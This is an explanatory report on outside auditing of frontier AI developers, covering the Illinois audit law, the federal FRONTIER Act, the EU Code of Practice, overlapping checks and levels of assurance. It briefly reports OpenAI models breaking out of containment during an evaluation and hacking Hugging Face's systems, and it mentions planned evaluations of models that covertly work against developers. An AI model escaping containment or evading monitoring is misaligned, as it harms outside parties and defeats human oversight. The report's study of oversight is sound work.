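# Rigour and Burden in the Outside Verification of Frontier AI Developers

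## What is a frontier AI audit, and what do rigour and burden mean?

A frontier AI audit is a systematic examination of a company that builds the most capable AI systems. A qualified outsider uses evidence that the public cannot see to check whether the company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet a standard. The idea comes from finance, aviation and product safety, where buyers and regulators cannot inspect everything themselves and do not rely on the seller's account alone.

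Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models and publish some of the results. Several kinds of outsider, from hired attackers to government institutes, now also test or review the models, and new laws and company pledges will add more. Each additional review adds to the company's burden. Whether it also raises the chance of finding a fault depends on what the new reviewer examines and how much of that others have already examined.

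### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level, but people draw the line in different places. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts general-purpose systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Lawmakers have preferred quantities that are easier to measure. According to the law firm Hunton, in *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the Illinois statute draws the line by the amount of computing used in training and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

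Brundage and colleagues argue for audits, and Brundage founded a nonprofit that campaigns for them, but their definitions are useful even to readers who disagree with the proposal. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a more formal assessment, in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. For frontier developers, they add that the auditor must be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. In January 2026 they judged that auditing in this full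 sense did not yet exist, though they counted a few recent reviews as early examples of the lightest grade.

A developer might claim that its controls prevent anyone from copying its models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the safeguards that the developer built around it. The Illinois law will soon require large developers to make a similar claim in writing, by describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. Measuring how long a hired attacker needs to reach the storage servers is evaluation, while confirming that only the people on the access list can open the files is verification. An audit would probably do both and then judge the result against a standard.

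Red teaming means testing a system or safeguard by trying to make it fail. It is related to penetration testing, an older practice in computer security in which testers search for undocumented failures and chain small weaknesses together. A red team testing the weights claim would try to get the files out, largely regardless of what the policy says.

### Rigour, assurance and burden

The rigour of a check is how likely it is to find a fault that is there, and how little it relies on the developer's word. Suppose company policy requires two people to approve every copy of the weights. An auditor who reads the policy and interviews its author learns what the rule is, but one who matches each entry in three months of copying logs to its approvals learns whether staff follow it, provided the logs are complete. The number of documents an auditor receives is a poor guide to rigour. In *Can independent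 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a million documents help an auditor no more than none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo says.

The weights claim is harder to check than most because it is a claim that something never happens. A red team that fails to extract the weights has shown only that the routes it tried are closed. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying the weights out of a datacentre on a USB stick, which is simple to do and hard to detect. They call the general difficulty the completeness problem, meaning that the auditor needs grounds for believing it has seen everything material.

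Assurance is the justified confidence that someone outside the company can draw from a check. It depends on what outsiders can learn about the check as well as on the check's rigour. Imagine an auditor who spends four months on the weights claim, finds two ways to copy the files unnoticed, and reports only to the board. The company closes both gaps, which makes the weights safer. But a customer, an insurer or a legislator has no more reason to believe the claim than before, and may not even know that an audit took place. Outsiders could learn similarly little about much of the real work at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found evaluators working under confidential contracts, and system cards (the reports that developers publish about new models) that sometimes left the evaluators unnamed.

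The paper proposes giving different readers different versions of the audit report, because publishing a full account of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them. The board, the executives and in some cases a regulator get the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did something similar for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. It read unredacted material and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. In Illinois, it is not yet clear who will see what. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the state will receive full audit reports, while according to Hunton, the state and the public will receive redacted ones. If the former is right, state officials will be able to draw more assurance from the same audit than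 anyone else can.

People can also have more confidence in an audit than its rigour justifies. Financial auditing has an "expectations gap", in which the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. A widely publicised certificate based on a quick reading of the weights policy would similarly produce unjustified confidence, which does not count as assurance.

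The verification burden consists of the fees, staff time, computing, delay and exposure of secrets that a check imposes on the developer. It excludes the work and expense of meeting the standard. If an audit leads the company to rebuild its storage system, the rebuilding counts as part of protecting model weights, and the company would need to do it whoever had pointed out the need. In practice the two are hard to separate, and Brundage and colleagues warn against judging an audit's burden without also considering the standard it applies.

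With weights, I would expect the exposure of secrets to matter more than the fee.

Every extra person with access to the storage gives a thief another way in, so a careless audit of the claim could make it less true. Brundage and colleagues accept that deep access can expose a company to leaks, theft or sabotage. They propose using secured rooms and monitored devices, and dividing the most sensitive material among auditors.

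### Who does the checking

The first checks on a developer come from its own security engineers, safety researchers and internal auditors. They see more than any outsider will, and they can act on a fault the same day. Internal audit departments have some independence from product teams, but Brundage and colleagues consider them too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own.

Contracted red teams are outside specialists the developer hires to attack a model or a safeguard. The developer has a large say in the scope, the timing and what becomes public. Customers and governments then have to trust what the company says about the tests, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*.

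Government institutes test models before release, with the developers' cooperation. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and their tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. AISI reports over 100 technical staff. CAISI has far fewer resources, and its head resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

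Compliance auditors check whether a developer did what the law requires, or what it promised in its frontier AI framework, a document describing how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A developer can pass such an audit by following a weak framework.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a time, with nearly the same access as an employee. US regulators already use a similar arrangement at large financial institutions and nuclear plants.

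Independent verification organisations are private bodies that a government would license or recognise to assess AI developers. In one version, the government sets a level of risk that developers must stay below, and the private bodies work out efficient ways to meet that limit.

Finally, some bodies oversee the auditors. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to set standards for the auditors of US public companies and inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues want a counterpart for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

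Faced with the weights claim, these checkers would plausibly divide up as follows.

| Checker | What it would examine | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | Whether the controls work from day to day | Storage systems, access lists, copying logs, past incidents |
| Contracted red team | Whether an attack gets the weights out | Its own attempts |
| Government institute | What a thief could do with the model, and perhaps whether the defences would stop a foreign state | Its own model tests, intelligence about attackers |
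| Compliance auditor | Whether the developer did what its framework says about weights | Framework, access lists, samples of logs, interviews |
| Embedded evaluator | How staff handle weights in practice | Observation, conversations, internal tools, the same lists and logs |
| Independent verification organisation | Whether the protection is good enough | Framework, access lists, logs, red-team reports, perhaps new tests |
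| Overseer of auditors | Whether an auditor's work supports its conclusion | The auditor's files, repeats of selected tests |

Internal auditors, compliance auditors and verification organisations would spend much of their time on the same documents. An embedded evaluator would read many of them too, as would the conventional security auditors who examine companies under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used schemes for general information security. Brundage and colleagues describe these conventional audits as mature and widely adopted, and checks on the protection of model weights as far less developed. A developer could therefore receive several clean reports on its general security without anyone having tested the specific ways its weights might leave the company.

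The overlap does the most harm when the shared document is wrong. Suppose the developer has placed a customised copy of a model in a datacentre that a customer controls, but the access list covers only the developer's own sites. Every checker who works from the list will find nothing wrong with it. This is a shared failure, a fault that all the checks miss for the same reason. A red team told to go after any copy, wherever it is, might find the gap, and so might an embedded evaluator who hears engineers talking about the customer's installation.

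A check complements an earlier one if it addresses a different question, uses new evidence or applies a different method. Otherwise it is a duplicate. Two checkers can read the same document and still complement each other if one assesses whether staff followed the copying rule and the other assesses whether the rule is strict enough, though both would miss the copy in the customer's datacentre.

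### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 6 July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as the first such law in the US. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audits as part of a wider move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Also in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of containment during an internal evaluation and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with the right to publish their findings. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external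 auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### Too little scrutiny, or too much of the same

Many people who work on evaluation think outsiders still see far too little. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, and that testing rarely lasts more than a few weeks and often lasts only days. Evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, which gives them a reason to soften bad news. The science is unsettled too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results show much beyond the specific settings of the test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other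 tools to back them up (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

The opposite worry is that developers will face several audits that cover the same ground. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. If each state came to require its own auditor, the same few engineers might have to explain the same access list several times a year. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, raised a related objection that the Illinois bill would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as CBS News reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms can do the work, but this does not address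 the complaint about standards. Small companies have more to fear than large ones, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some startups might give up launching a product because they could not manage even a light audit.

So far the duplication is more a possibility than a reality. Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws to require an audit, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three laws together amount to a national framework, which OpenAI has already written a governance document to fit. The case for more scrutiny is stronger, since the short testing periods and limited access are already evident. But it supports deeper access and better methods, which a second auditor with the same access list would not provide.

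Outside evaluations of a single company can overlap and still leave gaps. In November OpenAI named four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them deep access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether existing safeguards would detect a model that covertly works against its developers, and that METR will examine monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so their work may overlap. As ITPro describes them, none of the four engagements would test whether somebody could copy the model weights.

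## Which outside checks does a large developer face, and where do they overlap?

By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had laws on the safety of the most capable AI models, and Congress had a bill that would add more. Most of these rules require a developer to publish a written account of how it handles risk. Few require it to let an outsider check that account, and those few create the overlap that companies fear.

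### Disclosure in three states, an audit in one

California, New York and Illinois built their laws on a common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a frontier AI framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The laws differ in details such as the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 15 days in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to Levi and colleagues.

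California's law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that developers disclose the evidence behind their practices, and government bodies then verify the claims. Developers therefore don't have to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an audit either. Its text, from the New York State Senate, puts an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, in charge of implementation.

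California and New York both considered stronger outside checks than they enacted. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause shortly before they passed the bill in September 2025, probably because technology companies had argued in earlier disputes that compulsory audits were too burdensome. New York's first draft seems to have required a yearly audit as well. Legislators there certainly had outside checkers in mind, since the early State Senate text required protocols specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them. The reasons for the change are less clear in New York than in California.

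Two other California bills dealt with those who do the checking. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers that volunteered for certification some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, with rules for their conduct. Neither bill would have required frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit.

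Illinois kept the audit requirement in its bill, SB 315, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that will have to pay for the audits, supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports.

Yearly audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin on 1 January 2028, and a company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to hire an auditor. The auditor must check whether staff followed the framework, whether the developer published its report with each new model, whether it sent the state its regular summaries of risk from internal use, and whether it misled anyone about catastrophic risk. The audit report must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for these duties have the authority to carry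 them out. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different part of the Act, so the auditor checks incident reporting only against what the framework says about it.

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, without redactions. The developer may ban note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The clause mentions materials but not staff or systems, which matters if Chiodo is right that auditors need people more than documents. A company that didn't want to offer interviews could argue that the clause doesn't require them.

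The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must have some expertise in frontier safety. But the developer chooses the auditor, Illinois does not license auditors, and the Act does not stop the auditor from selling the developer other services.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version. The statute therefore supports Hunton's account of who sees which version over National Law Review's. However, another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

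The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. A company that promises more in its framework therefore runs a greater legal risk, and a compliance audit increases that risk by exposing broken promises.

### External evaluation in the European Union

The EU AI Act presumes a systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and requires the provider to evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Cooley groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws, as rules that mainly require companies to assess and disclose. That description is fair for the Act but less so for its Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply.

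Signatories of the Code agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. They may skip the external testing if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the full process. They may also skip it if they looked for qualified evaluators early enough and could not find any, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because qualified evaluators are so scarce, signatories might use this second exception often.

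Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself. Its AI Office can do so when a provider's documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including source code. These evaluations follow no set schedule, so a developer might go years without one or face one in the month after a release.

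### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill, would create one outside check for large developers and a second for the very largest. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists a referral to two House committees that day and no vote. The bill had not become law by early December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will need to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

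The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the states but measures company size differently. A large frontier developer has had, over the previous 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The federal and Illinois audit requirements therefore cover different sets of companies. A startup with $60 million in sales and $1.5 billion in training costs would need the federal audit but not the Illinois one, while a company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI in three years would need only the Illinois audit.

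Large developers would face a yearly federal compliance audit, starting within a year of enactment. The drafters took most of the wording on independence, fees, security precautions and report contents from the template that Illinois used. But the federal audit would cover only compliance with the framework, so an auditor would not have to check the reports on new models or the developer's public statements. The auditor would have broader access than in Illinois, since the text lists personnel and systems as well as materials. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a developer a month late with its audit could owe about $30 million.

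Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This organisation would in effect carry out a continuing adequacy assessment, judging whether the framework and the company's governance, monitoring and mitigations keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including risk from models the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months.

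The organisation would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see it first. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the organisation would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. By day 30, the developer would have to send the government a response containing the opinion and publish a redacted version of the original report. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop using the model.

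The government's access to compliance audits is less certain. One clause of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives lets officials request the audit report only in redacted form. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version, which would give the Under Secretary the whole audit report. The drafters may want to reconcile the two clauses.

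### Following the framework and having a good one

Suppose again that a developer's framework requires two people to approve every copy of its model weights. A compliance auditor samples 200 copies from the year's logs, finds two approvals for each, and passes the developer. An organisation assessing adequacy could reach a worse verdict from the same rule and logs, because a foreign intelligence service that controlled two engineers' laptops could approve its own copy even if the developer complied fully with the rule.

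Now suppose the developer rewrites the rule so that each approval needs a physical key and no copy can leave a secured network without a director's signature. The assessor is satisfied with the framework, but the next compliance audit finds that staff bypassed the procedure for 14 of 200 copies while rushing to release a model.

So the two checks complement each other, even though they use much of the same evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes the same division of labour, in which the verification organisation judges whether the framework would be adequate "when followed properly" and the auditor certifies that the company is following it.

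An adequacy assessment also offsets the incentive that the Illinois penalties create. If a company faces only a compliance audit, its safest course is to promise little. If a second body can judge the promises too weak, and the government can set minimum requirements for frameworks, as the federal bill provides, a vague framework no longer protects the company.

In practice, the two checks overlap under the bill. The developer's response to each assessment must include the verification organisation's finding on whether the developer conformed to its framework, which the compliance auditor also assesses. Some overlap is unavoidable, because it is hard to judge whether controls keep risk down without knowing whether they operate. But the bill has no clause letting the verification organisation rely on the compliance auditor's work, and it requires very large developers to meet every duty of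 the tiers below, so they would need both an auditor and a verification organisation.

Adequacy is also much harder to settle than compliance. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could agree on everything they found in the logs and still disagree about how much a new model will benefit medicine, or what chance of disaster that benefit would justify. Each assessor applying for a licence would have to propose its own benchmarks and methods for the Under Secretary to approve, so the verdict might depend partly on which assessor the developer hired.

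The licensing rules could make assessors more cautious. The Under Secretary must have grounds to revoke an assessor's licence if a model it verified proves to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Assessors therefore have a reason to recommend more fixes than they think necessary. That would add to the developer's costs, mostly the cost of meeting the standard rather than the cost of the check.

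### What companies accept voluntarily

The tests that CAISI and AISI run before release are voluntary for developers. The pledge in the White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

The six companies can meet the accord's pledge with either an auditor or an evaluator. A developer could hire a red team to attack one safeguard, which might add a complementary check, or it could cite the auditor that Illinois requires it to hire anyway, in which case the accord would add nothing.

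The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the House draft preceding the FRONTIER Act would have written CAISI into law and let it license the verification organisations. The July bill instead gives that power to the new Under Secretary.

### One developer in 2028

A hypothetical company had $4 billion in revenue in 2027. Over the past three years, it had $9 billion in revenue and spent $20 billion on AI. It is above every threshold. It sells in all three states and in Europe, has signed the EU's Code, and releases one model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on 1 September 2028.

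Suppose too that Congress enacts the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, in its July form but without the clause on state law. The first federal compliance audit is then due by 1 March 2028. The Under Secretary licenses the first verification organisation in October 2027, which gives the company until October 2028 to retain one. The company retains one in January 2028, and the reports arrive in June and December.

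| Check | Question | Main evidence | Date in 2028 | Duplicate or complementary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois compliance audit | Did the company follow its framework and meet its publication duties? | Framework, records, internal controls | Once, at a time the company chooses | Complementary on publication duties; otherwise overlaps with the next row |
| Federal compliance audit | Did the company follow its framework? | The same, plus staff and systems | By 1 March | Mostly duplicate of the Illinois audit |
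| Adequacy assessment | Do the framework and safeguards keep risk acceptable? | The same, plus risk monitoring and perhaps new tests | June and December | Complementary |
| Conformance finding by the same organisation | Did the company follow its framework? | The same as the federal audit | June and December | Mostly duplicate, though more frequent |
| External evaluation under the EU Code | What could the model do, and do the safeguards work? | The model | Before 1 September | Complementary to the audits |
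| CAISI and AISI tests | The same, perhaps with a focus on national security | The model, government expertise | Before 1 September, if the company agrees | Complementary where the tests differ from the EU evaluator's |
| Auditor or evaluator under the accord | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | Duplicate if the company names its Illinois auditor |
| Extra assessment ordered by the Under Secretary | Do earlier findings hold? Has risk changed? | Earlier files, new events | Only if ordered | Duplicate by design when it reproduces findings; otherwise complementary |
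| European Commission evaluation | Does the company comply? Is there a systemic risk? | The model, possibly source code | Only if the AI Office opens one | Complementary to the audits; may repeat earlier model tests |

California and New York have no row because they require no audit. All three state laws and the federal bill require the framework to cover the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations, but the company could probably use its European evaluation to meet this requirement.

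The clearest duplication is in checking whether the company followed its framework. In 2028 the company would receive four findings on this: one from the Illinois auditor, one from the federal auditor and two from the verification organisation. All three checkers would start with the framework and work through many of the same records. If the framework doesn't cover the copy of the weights in a customer's datacentre, all three could easily miss that copy.

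A developer could avoid much of the extra burden under the current texts. The requirements for the Illinois and federal auditors are so similar that one firm could plausibly do the fieldwork once and write two reports. Timing is the main obstacle. Illinois does not require a framework until 1 January 2028, so an audit finished by the federal deadline of 1 March would cover only two months of compliance with the Illinois rules. From the second year onwards, the company could reasonably have both audits done in the autumn, provided federal officials accepted the change of date. The verification organisation might also be able to act as compliance auditor, depending on conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary has yet to write.

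The summer checks are harder to simplify because the EU evaluator, CAISI and AISI would all want access to the new model, and the same engineers to explain it, in the weeks before release. Their results would add the most if they divided the work, for instance with one covering biological weapons and another cyberattacks. Neither the Code nor the federal bill requires them to coordinate.

### If federal law displaces state law

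The July version of the federal bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still pass laws that protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, or apply to companies in general. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the three state laws as the target. The states might still be able to argue that their obligations are not "new", since all three laws already exist, and a court would have to decide.

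Displacing state law would remove the Illinois audit from the imagined company's table, but the other three compliance findings would stay because they come from the federal bill. An easier fix for those would be a clause letting the verification organisation use the compliance auditor's findings.

Auditors would also no longer have to check the company's public statements or its summaries of internal-use risk, and nobody else performs that check. Developers above the Illinois threshold but below the federal one would lose their audit altogether. The clause on state law would take effect on enactment, while the federal framework and audit duties would begin a year later. If enactment came on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, and the federal ones would not bind anyone until March 2028.

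A state attorney general who opted in could receive the federal reports and sue, but only over violations of the federal law. European rules would apply as before.

The sponsors have since moved away from full displacement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Trahan released a new summary on 19 November that describes the federal law as a floor. State laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive, and weaker ones would be displaced. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. It is not obvious who would decide which law protects more when, for example, the Illinois audit covers more duties but the federal one gives the auditor better access.

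If the Illinois audit did survive, developers might still be able to avoid separate state and federal audits. The Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed lets the state's emergency management agency designate a federal law as a substitute if that law has incident reporting at least roughly as strict as the state's, addresses catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, and requires equivalent independent audits. A developer can then declare that it will comply through the federal law, and Illinois treats it as compliant to the extent that it follows that law, so one audit would count for both governments.

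The FRONTIER Act would probably meet most of these conditions. It has the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and defines them more widely, counting theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt, whereas Illinois counts it only if it leads to death or injury. The audit condition is less certain, because Illinois requires the substitute audit to cover incident reporting, and the federal auditor would review only the framework's provisions on incidents. Once a developer has made the declaration, a failure to comply with the federal law also violates the Illinois Act.

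The clause works only for federal law. If another state copied the Illinois audit, Illinois would have no equivalent way to accept it.

### The dispute over duplication and standards

The industry's main complaint is inconsistency between states. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not", as Keith reports. He warned that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and that some services might withdraw from difficult states. His examples were conflicting definitions of AI products and online safety laws that require age checks while limiting the data a company can keep to perform them, neither of which shows that frontier developers face duplicate audits.

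The federal sponsors respond that their bill gives developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. In the same statement Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, answers the worry about small companies by saying that the bill covers only a handful of developers. He is right, since a company must hire an auditor only if it spends at least $1 billion on AI. Whether developers would get a single standard depends on which version of the bill survives. A federal floor would let a stricter state keep its own audit, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the possibility that industry would be left with the same patchwork as before.

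State legislators object to displacement for a different reason. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The freeze was in the June discussion draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered. The July bill has no time limit, so his objection would apply to it more strongly. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and courts could deal with any direct conflicts.

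More states may well pass laws, but those laws won't necessarily require more audits. Fiefia's own bill, which failed this year but which he plans to reintroduce, would make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Further disclosure duties like these take staff time, especially where deadlines and definitions differ, but a company can often meet several of them with one document, as the Illinois law expressly allows for its reports on new models.

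TechNet's objection about missing standards is stronger, and the Illinois law does little to meet it. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standards exist for frontier AI, and the law names no body to write them. The Daily Herald reports that Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, compared the law at its signing to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel. The comparison supports regulating AI, but inspectors in those industries work from detailed technical standards, which Illinois lacks for AI.

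The federal sponsors have a fuller reply, which is that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and adequacy assessments, and would review the framework requirements every year. The Foundation for American Innovation considers this better than writing technical standards into the statute, where they would soon be out of date. But the reply doesn't cover the yearly compliance audit, for which the bill before the U.S. House refers to "generally accepted auditing approaches", much as Illinois does, without requiring anyone to define them. The first compliance auditors will have to decide for themselves how many copying logs to sample and how many missing approvals still count as substantial compliance.

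## What makes one audit more rigorous than another?

The Illinois law and the federal bill require audits but don't specify how thorough they must be. One auditor could read policies for a month, another could inspect storage systems for a year, and both could call their work an audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) their work reached, so that readers know how much confidence it supports and what the auditor took on trust. The authors based the levels on practice in other industries and their own judgement, and they give no measurements of how many faults an audit at each level would find. In several recent experiments, researchers have tested parts of an auditor's job by planting faults in AI models and seeing what it takes to find them.

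### Four levels of assurance

AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers a single AI system and typically takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. To assess the company, the auditor uses an organisation chart, a few interviews and written statements from staff, and takes the statements largely at face value. With this access, the auditor can find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or a safety policy that plainly contradicts other documents, but can't find out whether staff follow the policy.

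AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months at least and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor sees some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and information about past incidents. The auditor also interviews staff from several departments, repeats some of the company's tests, and confirms that the model under examination is the one customers use. The conclusions rest mainly on this direct evidence, but the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas resemble the rest and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

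At AAL-3, high assurance, the auditor stays for years, sees the full internals of every model, and can look into any system or decision. Automated monitoring runs throughout, and the auditor tracks computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. This level still requires trust that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high.

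AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to convince a sceptic. Several independently selected teams would make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers, and take apart samples of computer hardware to look for tampering. The idea comes from arms control, and under the proposal such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. The auditors would still have to assume that nobody had invented an entirely new way to cheat.

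In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. One reason is the completeness problem, which is hard to solve while companies and auditors cannot reliably account for all the computing power a company uses. Another is that the evidence most likely to convince outsiders is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Researchers had built sealed computing environments in which a developer and an evaluator can run a test together without seeing each other's secrets, but at that point had tried them only on small models outside commercial use. Finally, an engineer can switch off a safeguard a minute after the auditor has checked it, so the audit's conclusions hold only if monitoring continues. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

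### The weights claim at levels 1 and 2

Suppose an auditor at AAL-1 examines the claim that nobody can copy a developer's model weights. Access at this level is mostly to the model, and querying it reveals almost nothing about where the developer stores its files, so the auditor depends on the written policy, a few interviews and a signed statement from the head of security. The auditor should notice if the policy requires one approval for each copy when the developer promised two in its published framework, but probably won't notice if both documents require two and engineers routinely skip the second.

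An auditor at AAL-2 would probably ask for the copying logs, match a sample of entries to their approvals, and interview the people who run the storage systems. These checks would likely reveal the skipped approvals. They would also help with what Brundage and colleagues call a boundary mismatch, where a company protects its public product well but leaves its weight storage or internal code exposed. Brundage and colleagues point out that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. But the auditor could still miss the customised copy in a customer's datacentre, because the samples come from the company's own records.

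For this claim, deeper access has to mean access to storage systems, logs and engineers, because seeing more of the model's internals would not help the auditor find that copy.

### Access, information and time

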